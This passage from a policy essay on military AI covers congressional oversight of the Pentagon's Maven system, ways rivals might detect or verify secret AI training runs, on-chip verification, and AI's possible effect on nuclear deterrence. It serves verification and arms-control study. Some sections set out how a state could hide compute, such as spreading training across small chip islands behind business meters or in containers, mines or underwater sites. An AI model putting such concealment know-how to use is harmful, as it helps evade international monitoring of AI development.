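If one record in a hundred is bad, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The testers could then see whether Maven flagged it. A small team could do this in a few weeks, and it might have exposed the weakness before the war, though it probably would not have found the record for that school.

However, these centres depend on the Pentagon for contracts, which gives them some reason not to embarrass the officials who pay them, even though they have no reason to please an AI company. Congress could reduce this problem by having assessors send their findings to the defence committees and the Pentagon at the same time. The committees would then have what Rogers lacked in March without having to seek it out.

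### Publishing a summary

The remaining remedy, proposed by Representative Valerie Foushee, is a review of the risks from the Pentagon's advanced AI, with an unclassified summary for the public due within 30 days of the report to Congress. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an AI system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10²³ operations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 10 billion weights crosses that threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion fragments of text, so the review would cover nearly every general-purpose model on the Pentagon's networks.

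A review this broad could easily become a list of generalities. The surveillance court's published opinions are more informative because each applies the law to something an agency did. Readers of the 2011 opinion could learn what the agency had collected, why it was unlawful and what the judge required, even though officials had blacked out many technical details.

The inspector general's report on Maven is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. Even two sentences could describe the kind of fault the inspectors found and whether the Pentagon had fixed it. If the fault was that Maven failed to detect outdated records, an enemy could exploit it by moving weapons into buildings that American databases list as harmless. That is a good reason to repair the fault before publishing, but Congress could set a deadline so that the repair does not delay publication indefinitely.

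## Can a rival detect or verify a secret programme?

Unlike Congress, a foreign government cannot demand documents about a secret programme or block its funding. It has to detect the programme with its own spies, satellites and analysts, unless the other side agrees to verification.

### What a large training run leaves behind

Besides chips, electricity and engineers, a large training run needs buildings and cooling equipment. People without secret information regularly find the data centres that house them. The research group Epoch AI locates them using land-use maps, gas turbine permits and satellite pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

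Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the most powerful AI data centre of 2026. In September, Epoch AI put the power of the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a more typical large site, which draws 237 MW, cost about $9 billion and has the computing power of 199,000 H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

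Secret purchases can also become public because so many people have to know about them. In May 2026 current and former officials revealed that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for American spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The Chinese military itself reveals a good deal in its published requests to suppliers, which CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls "strikingly explicit". Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records for the data company WireScreen and found many that specified Nvidia chips despite American export controls.

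### How large a hidden run would have to be

The training run in the earlier example needed 35,000 chips to finish in 100 days. A patient government could spread the same work over 740 days and use only about 4,700. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, does this calculation for a run about eight times larger, with 10²⁷ operations. Each chip does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (twice the speed assumed earlier, because it uses less precise arithmetic), and 740 days is 64 million seconds. The run therefore needs

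10²⁷ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁴ × 6.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 20,000 chips,

which would draw about 32 MW, as much as 26,000 American homes.

But if chips and training methods keep improving quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake one who trains slowly. Parshall estimates that, at today's rates of improvement, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting. Finishing 10²⁷ operations in that time would take about 107,000 chips and 170 MW of power. A two-year run makes sense only if an international agreement has slowed everyone else down. A secret programme therefore has to be very large if it is meant to win an open race, but can be several times smaller if it is meant to cheat on an agreed pause.

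### What satellite images show

The most distinctive feature of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment becomes less conspicuous at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by a type of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

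Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from one test of image-recognition software. The software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies presumably have better pictures and other information. But nobody was hiding the sites in the test. If a state deliberately concealed its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide.

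A government could put a secret data centre in several places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100s could train a model underwater, but that technicians would have great trouble reaching the machines to repair them. Mines are easier to work in, and an ordinary industrial building is easier still, because lorries and staff arriving there would not look unusual. The site also does not have to use the public grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which is less than some aircraft carriers' reactors can produce.

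### The odds of finding it

Parshall gives the most detailed estimate for a deliberately scattered training run. Developers can split training among many small "islands" of chips, each with its own copy of the model, which exchange results only occasionally. The largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

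Suppose someone in the United States wants to do 10²⁶ operations within two years on islands of 16 chips. The run needs about 130 islands. Each draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes, so the owner hides it behind the electricity meter of a much larger business. About 235,000 American sites are big enough to conceal an island, so a random visit has about one chance in 1,800 of finding one. Inspectors would need to make about 2,700 visits a year for two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one island. That is manageable, since America's workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A run a tenth of the size would need only 13 islands, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 visits a year.

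Electricity companies have caught people stealing power this way. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing it at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip island. The local utility compared the power leaving its substations with the readings on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

But these figures assume that every visit to an island finds it and that investigators can trust the grid's records. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies. It fails when the government itself is hiding the programme, because it can falsify the records, leave out a military base or generate its own power. Neither Washington nor Beijing can therefore use Parshall's result to estimate its chance of finding the other's state project.

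The AI Futures Project has estimated something closer to that. Its scenario was a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, with a competent Chinese effort to divert chips starting a year before the deal. It gave an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence", according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out their side of the plan well, and the project's researchers disagreed about it. As a rough guide, 0.1% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide is about 20,000, the number in the two-year run above.

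"Unambiguous" also matters a great deal here. American analysts might have strong suspicions about a programme of that size long before they had proof.

### What leaves almost no trace

None of these methods helps much with the kinds of secret AI that armed forces are most likely to have. Fine-tuning is the clearest example. One treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would forbid further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations. At the speed used in the original 35,000-chip example, 100 chips could do that in

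10²³ ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days, inside the shipping container described above. A rival with excellent satellites would have almost no chance of noticing.

Copying a model is easier to hide than training one. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, and a government that steals a rival's model skips the training that others could detect. The victim may find traces of the break-in on its own computers, but other countries would have nothing to see until someone used the model.

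New training methods exist mainly in researchers' heads and notes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, some aimed at covert projects, but a rival acting alone mostly has to watch people. This has occasionally worked. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If a country's best AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing today, it would be weaker evidence of a secret programme, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

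A secret project inside a known data centre is also hard to recognise. Epoch AI can estimate the chips and power at Google's Omaha site, but it labels its guess about who uses them "speculative". Researchers can sometimes tell from changes in a site's power use whether its chips are training a model or answering questions, but not whether the questions come from a civilian or military user.

### How evidence changes a rival's estimate

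Since proof is rare, a rival has to decide how much each piece of imperfect evidence should change its mind. Suppose it starts by giving a secret programme a probability of 0.3. Then its analysts find a heavily guarded building with far too much cooling for its size. They think they would see such a sign in 80% of cases where a programme exists, and in 30% of cases where it doesn't, because armed forces also build command centres and ordinary data centres. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

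(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.53,

just above the 0.5 at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. The result depends heavily on how often innocent states produce the same sign. If the figure were 60% instead of 30%, the probability would rise only to 0.36.

Now suppose that the analysts find no such building, and the other state lets inspectors in. They find nothing, but inspections of this kind miss half of real programmes. The probability falls from 0.3 to

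(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.18.

Nuclear inspectors aim for a higher detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) takes about 90% as the standard for large diversions of nuclear material. If an inspection with that detection rate found nothing, the probability that the rival has a secret programme would fall to 0.04.

But even a poor inspection may avert a war. After the alarming sign, the rival puts the probability of a secret programme at 0.53. If an inspection that catches more than one programme in eight then found nothing, that estimate would fall back below 0.5, the level at which the rival would attack. A rival that expected a quick war with few losses might attack at 0.25, and the inspection would then have to catch about 71% of programmes.

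Repeating an inspection helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because each inspection may miss a programme for the same reason. If two independent inspections each miss half of real programmes and both find nothing, the original probability of 0.3 would fall to about 0.10. But if the programme is in a mine that inspectors never visit, ten clean inspections of the declared data centres provide little more evidence than one.

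The analysts also have to guess the percentages, because nobody has a set of known secret AI programmes to measure them on. Guesses can easily go wrong when a government is already suspicious. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing could hide a data centre for very advanced AI. Webster says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that China would conceal any evidence of a covert programme. That's true, but China would also build a large command complex if it had no such programme, so the construction alone should barely change the estimate. The lack of evidence should lower it a little, though an analyst who treats that lack as proof of good concealment will never lower it. If a real site that size would show public signs 40% of the time, finding none lowers an estimate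 of 0.3 to about 0.20.

### Counting chips

A verification agreement has to establish that inspectors know about all the relevant chips, and then what those chips are doing. Counting chips establishes only how many there are and where they are.

Inspectors would begin at the factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them, three firms supply their specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Officials would register each new chip and track it to a known data centre. Governments would also declare the chips they already have. If the factories' records show many more chips than the declarations do, someone may have a hidden stock.

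Chips that have already been sold are the hardest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. They think further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power. Most of these chips may well be doing ordinary commercial work, but 3% of them would be enough for the two-year run.

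No international register of AI chips exists. The available information comes from export licences, company sales records and outside estimates. BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* reports that American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments. Trackers may help catch smugglers, but they are a poor basis for an agreement with the country that receives the chips.

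### Inspecting sites

Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), governments would declare their large data centres. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone later moved them or tampered with the equipment. They would also look for hidden rooms, as in other kinds of inspection. To find undeclared sites, analysts would combine satellite images, news reports and suppliers' records, and inspectors would then visit the suspicious ones, ideally at short notice. Baker and colleagues accept that analysts and inspectors would struggle to find an underwater site or any other well-hidden one with good security.

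Nuclear inspectors already do most of these things, but no comparable inspectorate exists for AI. Visits to military bases would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because a government has the most to hide there, whether or not it is breaking the agreement.

### Building checks into the chip

Inspectors cannot watch every calculation, so some researchers want AI chips to record how they are used. Aarne and Petrie explain how rival governments could come to trust the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier. The security processor would prove how a chip has been used or enforce agreed rules, and its casing would disable the device if anyone opened it.

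Every government would have to believe that the processor has no back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design and making engineers from all sides justify each choice in it. Each bloc could also build the casings for the other bloc's chips, since it would then want casings the other cannot open. Inspectors would also watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production and inspectors tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99%. Random testing works well against a plan to train a large model in secret, which takes thousands of altered chips. It is much weaker against theft, because an attacker may be able to extract a model's weights through a single compromised device.

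Governments already distrust each other's chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, according to Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia replied, "No kill switches. No spyware," as quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting*. Yet some verification plans need functions close to location reporting and remote locking. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept these functions if they came from an American company alone, and the hidden trackers give them a good argument for refusing.

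Nobody makes the complete device that Aarne and Petrie describe, but some of its components exist. Nvidia sells chips that can protect data while processing it and prove which software they are running, and open-source security processors are available.

### Proving what a computer did

A developer could also let inspectors check its record of a training run without handing over the model. During training, it saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. Later, the inspectors pick a few intervals at random. A machine that both sides trust checks the saved copies against their fingerprints and repeats the training between them to see whether it produces nearly the same weights. It reports only whether the record was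 accurate and erases everything else.

The inspectors need to repeat only a little of the work. If the developer has faked one interval in 20, checking 60 intervals chosen at random will expose this about 95% of the time. The training data also stays inside the machine, though someone has to decide in advance which questions the machine may answer. Revealing whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations gives away very little, but no intelligence agency would want to disclose whether the data included intercepted Chinese messages.

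The trusted machine is the weak point because each side would suspect the other of tampering with it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues propose a data centre dedicated to such checks, which both sides would have verified. They think governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

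In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that no technology for verifying AI computing was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. It recommended building hardware on which researchers could practise evading verification and detecting evasion, followed by a pilot data centre. Cryptographers can prove that a calculation is correct without anyone repeating it, but speeding this up for AI is one of the problems for which the institute wants to offer prizes.

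Even a perfect proof of compliance covers only the computers that a government has declared. A hidden data centre could break the rules while a declared one was shown to follow them, so the proof has to be combined with chip counting.

### When inspection reveals too much

Better technology may not be enough if a government fears what inspectors would learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control. Both sides would save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each needs to check that the other is complying. Access that is good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal where the weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if

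v ≤ s,

where v is the least that the inspectors need to see and s is the most that the host can safely show.

In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons had to investigate the security units that hid them and also protected Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those units, so Iraq's fear of the inspectors was partly justified.

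The running example shows why governments so often refuse inspections. War would leave the host worse off by 0.2. If the host were certain that refusing inspectors meant war, it would accept a loss of security of up to 0.2 to let them in. If it put the risk of war at 10%, it would accept a loss of at most 0.02. Governments usually do not expect to be attacked, so even fairly modest risks from inspection seem too high to them.

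Inspectors can sometimes avoid exposing a weapon's secrets by measuring only one thing. A 1987 treaty required Moscow to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a device that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, so American inspectors could check the missile without seeing the warhead's design. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement, because nobody can examine a model's weights and reliably establish what it will do.

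Where AI falls depends on what the inspectors want to know. The total number of chips in a country is fairly safe to reveal, and outsiders can already estimate much of it. The size of a declared training run is a little more sensitive, but a narrow proof could confirm it without exposing the model. So v could plausibly be below s for limits on very large runs, once the technology works. Visits would still show a rival where the important buildings are and how to damage them, which a government would have to weigh if it feared sabotage of the kind Hendrycks and his co-authors propose.

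Secret adaptation and secret use are much harder to detect or verify. To confirm that a model on a classified network isn't looking for weaknesses in a rival's nuclear command, inspectors would need to see its prompts, its documents and perhaps its weights. An inspector who left with the weights would have the model itself, whereas one who had studied a missile would still have to build it. The host could also switch the model to a different task an hour after the inspectors left. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is least likely to work when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. General AI models fit that description closely.

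Two governments could therefore agree to cap their largest training runs and have a reasonable chance of catching a serious violation, while each went on adapting existing models in secret. Each would have to rely on spies to find out how the other was using those models, and would have to judge the other's intentions from the imperfect signals that Patell and Guest describe.

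## Does hidden AI endanger nuclear deterrence?

States have most reason to fear a rival's hidden AI system if it could help destroy their nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike force can be much poorer and weaker than its enemy and still be too dangerous to attack. If AI made that force vulnerable, the stronger side might no longer be deterred from attacking.

### What a disarming strike would take

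Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could find and destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the rival's nuclear command system (the sensors, bunkers and radios through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response). Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Each is so difficult that an attacker would probably have to combine them and carry out most of the attack within minutes.

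Small gaps add up quickly. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry nuclear missiles. The attacker has a 95% chance of destroying any one submarine and a 99% chance of destroying any one launcher. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying everything is

0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 0.22.

The attacker would miss something almost four times in five. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine survived and fired 100 warheads, defences that stopped 95% of them would still let about five through.

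In reality the chances would not be independent, because a new kind of sensor might expose every submarine at once, and a countermeasure the attacker had overlooked might hide them all. A breakthrough could therefore raise the chance of complete success well above 22%, but the attacker would still risk losing its cities to retaliation if it had overlooked anything.

How hard the task is also depends on the country targeted. Britain relies entirely on submarines and normally keeps only one or so on patrol, so an attacker would have very few vessels to find. Russia has silos, bombers and mobile launchers as well as submarines.

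### The case that AI could do it

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The following decade would then bring

10 years × 10 = 100 years

of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond the level once expected for the end of its service life.

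The example is an illustration, not a forecast, but the paper describes one way it might begin. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can be used to make very sensitive magnetic detectors, but they must be kept extremely cold. If AI helped to find a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures, a navy could more easily spread such detectors across the sea. In February 2026 the paper reported promising early work on such materials but no confirmed breakthrough.

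The tenfold figure applies only to research. A navy would still have to build the detectors, place them in waters its enemy patrols, and learn to tell a submarine from a wreck or a decoy. AI might speed up some of that work too, but probably by less than tenfold.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence has to spend ten times as much as the side building missiles to keep up. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and in one example the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, laser satellites to search the top 200 metres of the sea, and tens of thousands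 of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles with small warheads might also reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral restraint on launching one.

The saving would probably be smaller, judging by Pimpale's own figures. Research and administration make up about half to 70% of spending at two rocket companies. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the cost of building and launching the rockets. That is possible, because some of that cost is also desk work and many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, but it is an optimistic estimate.

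### Why it would be so hard

Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has noticed the other. A navy can also confuse a search with decoys that play recordings of its submarines. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be much weaker if research sped up tenfold.

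AI is more likely to help find mobile launchers. The United States probably has far more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting through such material. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a launcher may move before a weapon arrives. The launcher's owner can also hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks, and drive at night under cloud. None of these measures requires good AI, so a state that is behind in AI can still protect its launchers.

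Missile defence has a similar problem, because decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible threat to command systems, and also the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts. An attacker couldn't test malware on the real network without risking discovery, and discovery might look like the start of a war. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed.

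Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe the system had identified every decoy, although nobody could have tested it in a real attack.

Some people think a first strike could benefit the attacker without destroying every enemy weapon. Under the usual theory of deterrence, it hardly matters whether a strike destroys 50% or 90% of a large arsenal, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long included damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could help a first strike destroy many more weapons, even if some survived. Leaders who believe in damage limitation may then take risks that the usual theory rules out.

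Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a technological lead would become a decisive strategic advantage. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. Together with South Korea, it has about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but it cannot make North Korea give up what its leaders care about most. These examples are good reasons to doubt that wealth or software alone would let one state dominate a nuclear-armed state, but they are less convincing if AI could destroy that state's nuclear weapons, since North Korea's arsenal is part of what protects it.

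Much therefore depends on whether a state can develop military uses of AI faster than its rivals can adapt. If a new way of finding launchers takes five years to build and two years to counter, the launchers stay safe. If it takes three months to build but still two years to counter, the attacker has an advantage for most of two years. Even then, the attacker's armed forces would have to learn to use the method, and its leaders would have to trust it enough to start a nuclear war.

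### What a state could hide, and what its rival might fear

Rivals would see most of Pimpale's projects years in advance. Nobody can secretly put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, and a worldwide network of undersea sensors would be hard to conceal. But Winter-Levy notes that if the United States used AI software to get more out of intelligence it already collects, other states might not know that anything had changed.

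I think a hidden advance is therefore most likely to threaten mobile launchers and command networks, and less likely to threaten submarines. It would probably not be enough for a disarming strike, because an attacker would also need visible equipment. It could still be dangerous if that equipment was already in place for another purpose, such as tracking ordinary warships.

Even the suspicion of an AI breakthrough can do harm. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, if very advanced AI challenges nuclear deterrence, countries will take serious risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. A government that merely believes AI will threaten its ability to retaliate might let junior commanders launch its missiles, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Either step would make its missiles harder to destroy but also raise the risk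 of an accident.

Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every five years, and its officers mistake an alarm for a real attack one time in 1,000. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.999⁶ ≈ 0.6%.

Now suppose the country halves the time for checking because it fears a hidden system, and officers are then wrong one time in 50. The chance rises to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but the fear raises the danger even if the hidden system doesn't exist.

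Pruet and colleagues argue, conversely, that a government has less reason to attack or escalate if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. A state can gain this time without learning its rival's secrets, for example by keeping more submarines at sea.

### Confidence and dangerous automation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that the risk depends heavily on how secure a state feels. A government confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from handing nuclear tasks to unreliable software, but one that fears losing its leaders or weapons in a surprise attack may accept the unreliability in return for speed.

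His evidence comes mainly from the United States and Russia. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most sensitive nuclear tasks. When the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles wanted a crew on board. Russia is weaker in conventional forces and has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, though experts dispute how close it is to deployment. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders who feared a decapitating strike built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Most accounts say that if there were signs of a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, Perimeter would pass authority to launch to lower-ranking officers.

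Horowitz accepts that the evidence is thin. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and very little is public about how they use AI. The American and Russian cases also differ in other ways. Horowitz suggests autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which could explain Russia's choices even if its second strike played no part. Perimeter and Poseidon are not evidence about modern AI. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation, so their behaviour could test the argument.

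If he is right, one state's hidden AI could lead another to automate. For example, if Chinese leaders suspected that an American system could track their launchers, they might automate their own warning network, which would endanger both countries.

Automation is most dangerous when people trust it more than its reliability warrants. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people monitoring equipment with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when other instruments showed it was wrong. Horowitz expects trust to fall after accidents, sometimes too far, and then gradually to match how well the technology works. A nuclear power would do better to keep AI out of its warning system until then. But good software might also identify a false alarm quickly and give leaders more time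 to think, so rejecting AI altogether would give up that possible benefit.

### The KGB's computer

The Soviet Union once tried to calculate whether its enemy might attack, in a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest official account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government declassified in 2015 with parts blacked out.

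According to the review, by 1979 the KGB was running a computer model that combined 40,000 weighted facts about military, political and economic strength. About 200 employees fed it data. Its designers reportedly chose the kinds of facts they thought had decided the Second World War. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. The designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results every month.

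A low score did not mean that anyone was preparing to attack. If Soviet power stayed the same, American power had to grow by only 12.5% to bring the score down to the danger line, because

45 ÷ 1.125 = 40.

An economic boom in California could therefore have moved the Soviet Union closer to an alarm about nuclear war.

The review could not determine how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. It found no sign that the military had tied its plans to the score. One partly blacked-out passage mentions a possible Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the surviving text does not identify the source. The board suspected that the model appealed to Politburo members because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

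RYaN also relied on human reporting. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack. A catalogue from November 1984, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists signs for Soviet-bloc spies to monitor, including changes in politicians' routines, blood donation drives, the slaughter of livestock and money moving to banks in neutral countries. A spy's message could take much longer to reach Moscow than a missile, which might arrive in less than half an hour.

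Many accounts link RYaN to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on higher alert during the exercise. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), a study that draws on files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, argues that RYaN could not have caused the alarm. According to the study, RYaN began in 1979 as research into whether computers could help intelligence analysts, was not in use until 1984, and may never have worked fully. Western intelligence probably confused RYaN's computer with another Soviet model, which compared the two sides' overall strength.

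Some of the files fit this account well. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) recorded in August 1984, nine months after the Able Archer exercise, that the KGB had developed a new system for detecting preparations for a first strike. The German documents also mention software trouble, disputed indicators and a shortage of trained staff. But they don't show whether there were two computers, as Colom Piella acknowledges, and the Soviet files are still closed. Human reporting had already begun by the time of the exercise, though the full system may not have been running.

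Historians also disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some of them genuinely feared an attack, and criticised American analysts who had confidently dismissed Soviet warnings in 1984 as propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, thinks the Soviets were frightened but also exaggerating. Either way, the evidence does not show that a computer nearly started a nuclear war.

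The Soviet case shows how a secret warning system can go wrong without its owner or its enemy noticing. Warsaw Pact sources believed that new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could fly 2,500 km and reach Moscow, but their actual range was 1,800 km, which was too short. American officials could have disputed the 2,500 km figure if they had known how much it mattered, though Moscow might not have believed them. Spies asked to look for signs of war also have a reason to report every blood drive they hear about, and their reports can then confirm their leaders' fears.

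A modern AI model could process far more data than the KGB's computer, but it would still have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated ones. Rare events cause a further problem. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in a given month is one in 10,000. A system that catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in only 1% of other months would be right about

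(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

of the times it raised an alarm. Leaders who heard only that the system was "99% accurate" could make a terrible mistake.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The American defence act for fiscal 2025, passed a month after the Biden–Xi statement, made it national policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. That policy is separate from the Biden rule that President Trump later rescinded. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command, over objections from several nuclear-armed states, including the United States.

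These promises cover the decision to launch but still allow much use of AI before it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who always believed the computer would also have satisfied a rule that a person must decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly criticizes the nuclear powers for not agreeing on definitions, detailed rules or means of holding each other to account.

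Nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps a promise not to automate nuclear launch. In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still described the American and Chinese position as informal. Schwartz and Horowitz think verifying a ban on automated launch might be impossible, because no state would let an enemy inspect its nuclear command software. They argue that a formal treaty would still make the consequences of being caught worse, especially if each country also wrote the ban into its own law.

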